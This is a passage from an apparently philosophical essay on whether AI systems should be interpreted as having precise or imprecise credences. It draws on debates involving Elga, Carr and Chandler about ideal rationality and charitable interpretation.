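Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational agents. He allows that some theories of imprecise choice may describe how less-than-ideal agents should act on the imprecise credences they have. Carr sets the psychological question aside and grants that creatures like us may be better represented by imprecise credences. So both could be right about rationality even if a real AI has an imprecise credence. An interpreter who infers that an AI has a sharp credence from the claim that it ought to have one is assuming that the AI is perfectly rational.

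It is also unclear what the ideal is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides treat precise credences as an ideal of some kind. Defenders of precision think that only limited computing power and self-knowledge keep us from reaching it. Their opponents think an agent also needs ideal evidence, such as knowledge of a coin's bias. Without such evidence, they think, even an agent with unlimited computing power might lack precise credences, and perhaps should. Giving an AI more computing power would bring it closer to the first ideal but would not improve its evidence about the stranger's bag.

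The language models in the experiments described earlier often broke the rules of probability, so we can't assume that training brings a system close to ideal rationality. Training rewards success on the tasks a developer chose. An AI that had often been offered bets on both sides of the same proposition would probably learn to accept at least one of them, though as Chandler's proof shows, it could do that with an imprecise credence. An AI that had only ever been offered single bets would have had no pressure to learn to accept at least one of a pair.

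*Should you go with your best guess?* similarly argues that comparing sets of beliefs by their average utility over some collection of problems requires deciding how much weight each problem gets, and that this decision already involves the kind of probability judgment in dispute. It also argues that even if an agent with unlimited powers ought to have precise credences, this wouldn't tell a limited agent what to believe.

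Charitable interpretation requires assuming only that the AI is roughly rational, and it is safest when it relies on norms that defenders of sharp and imprecise credences both accept. Both would expect an AI that has seen 10,000 tosses to have a credence close to the observed frequency. They disagree about the stranger's bag, so an interpreter who uses charity to decide what an AI believes in that case relies on a disputed theory of rationality as well as on facts about the AI.
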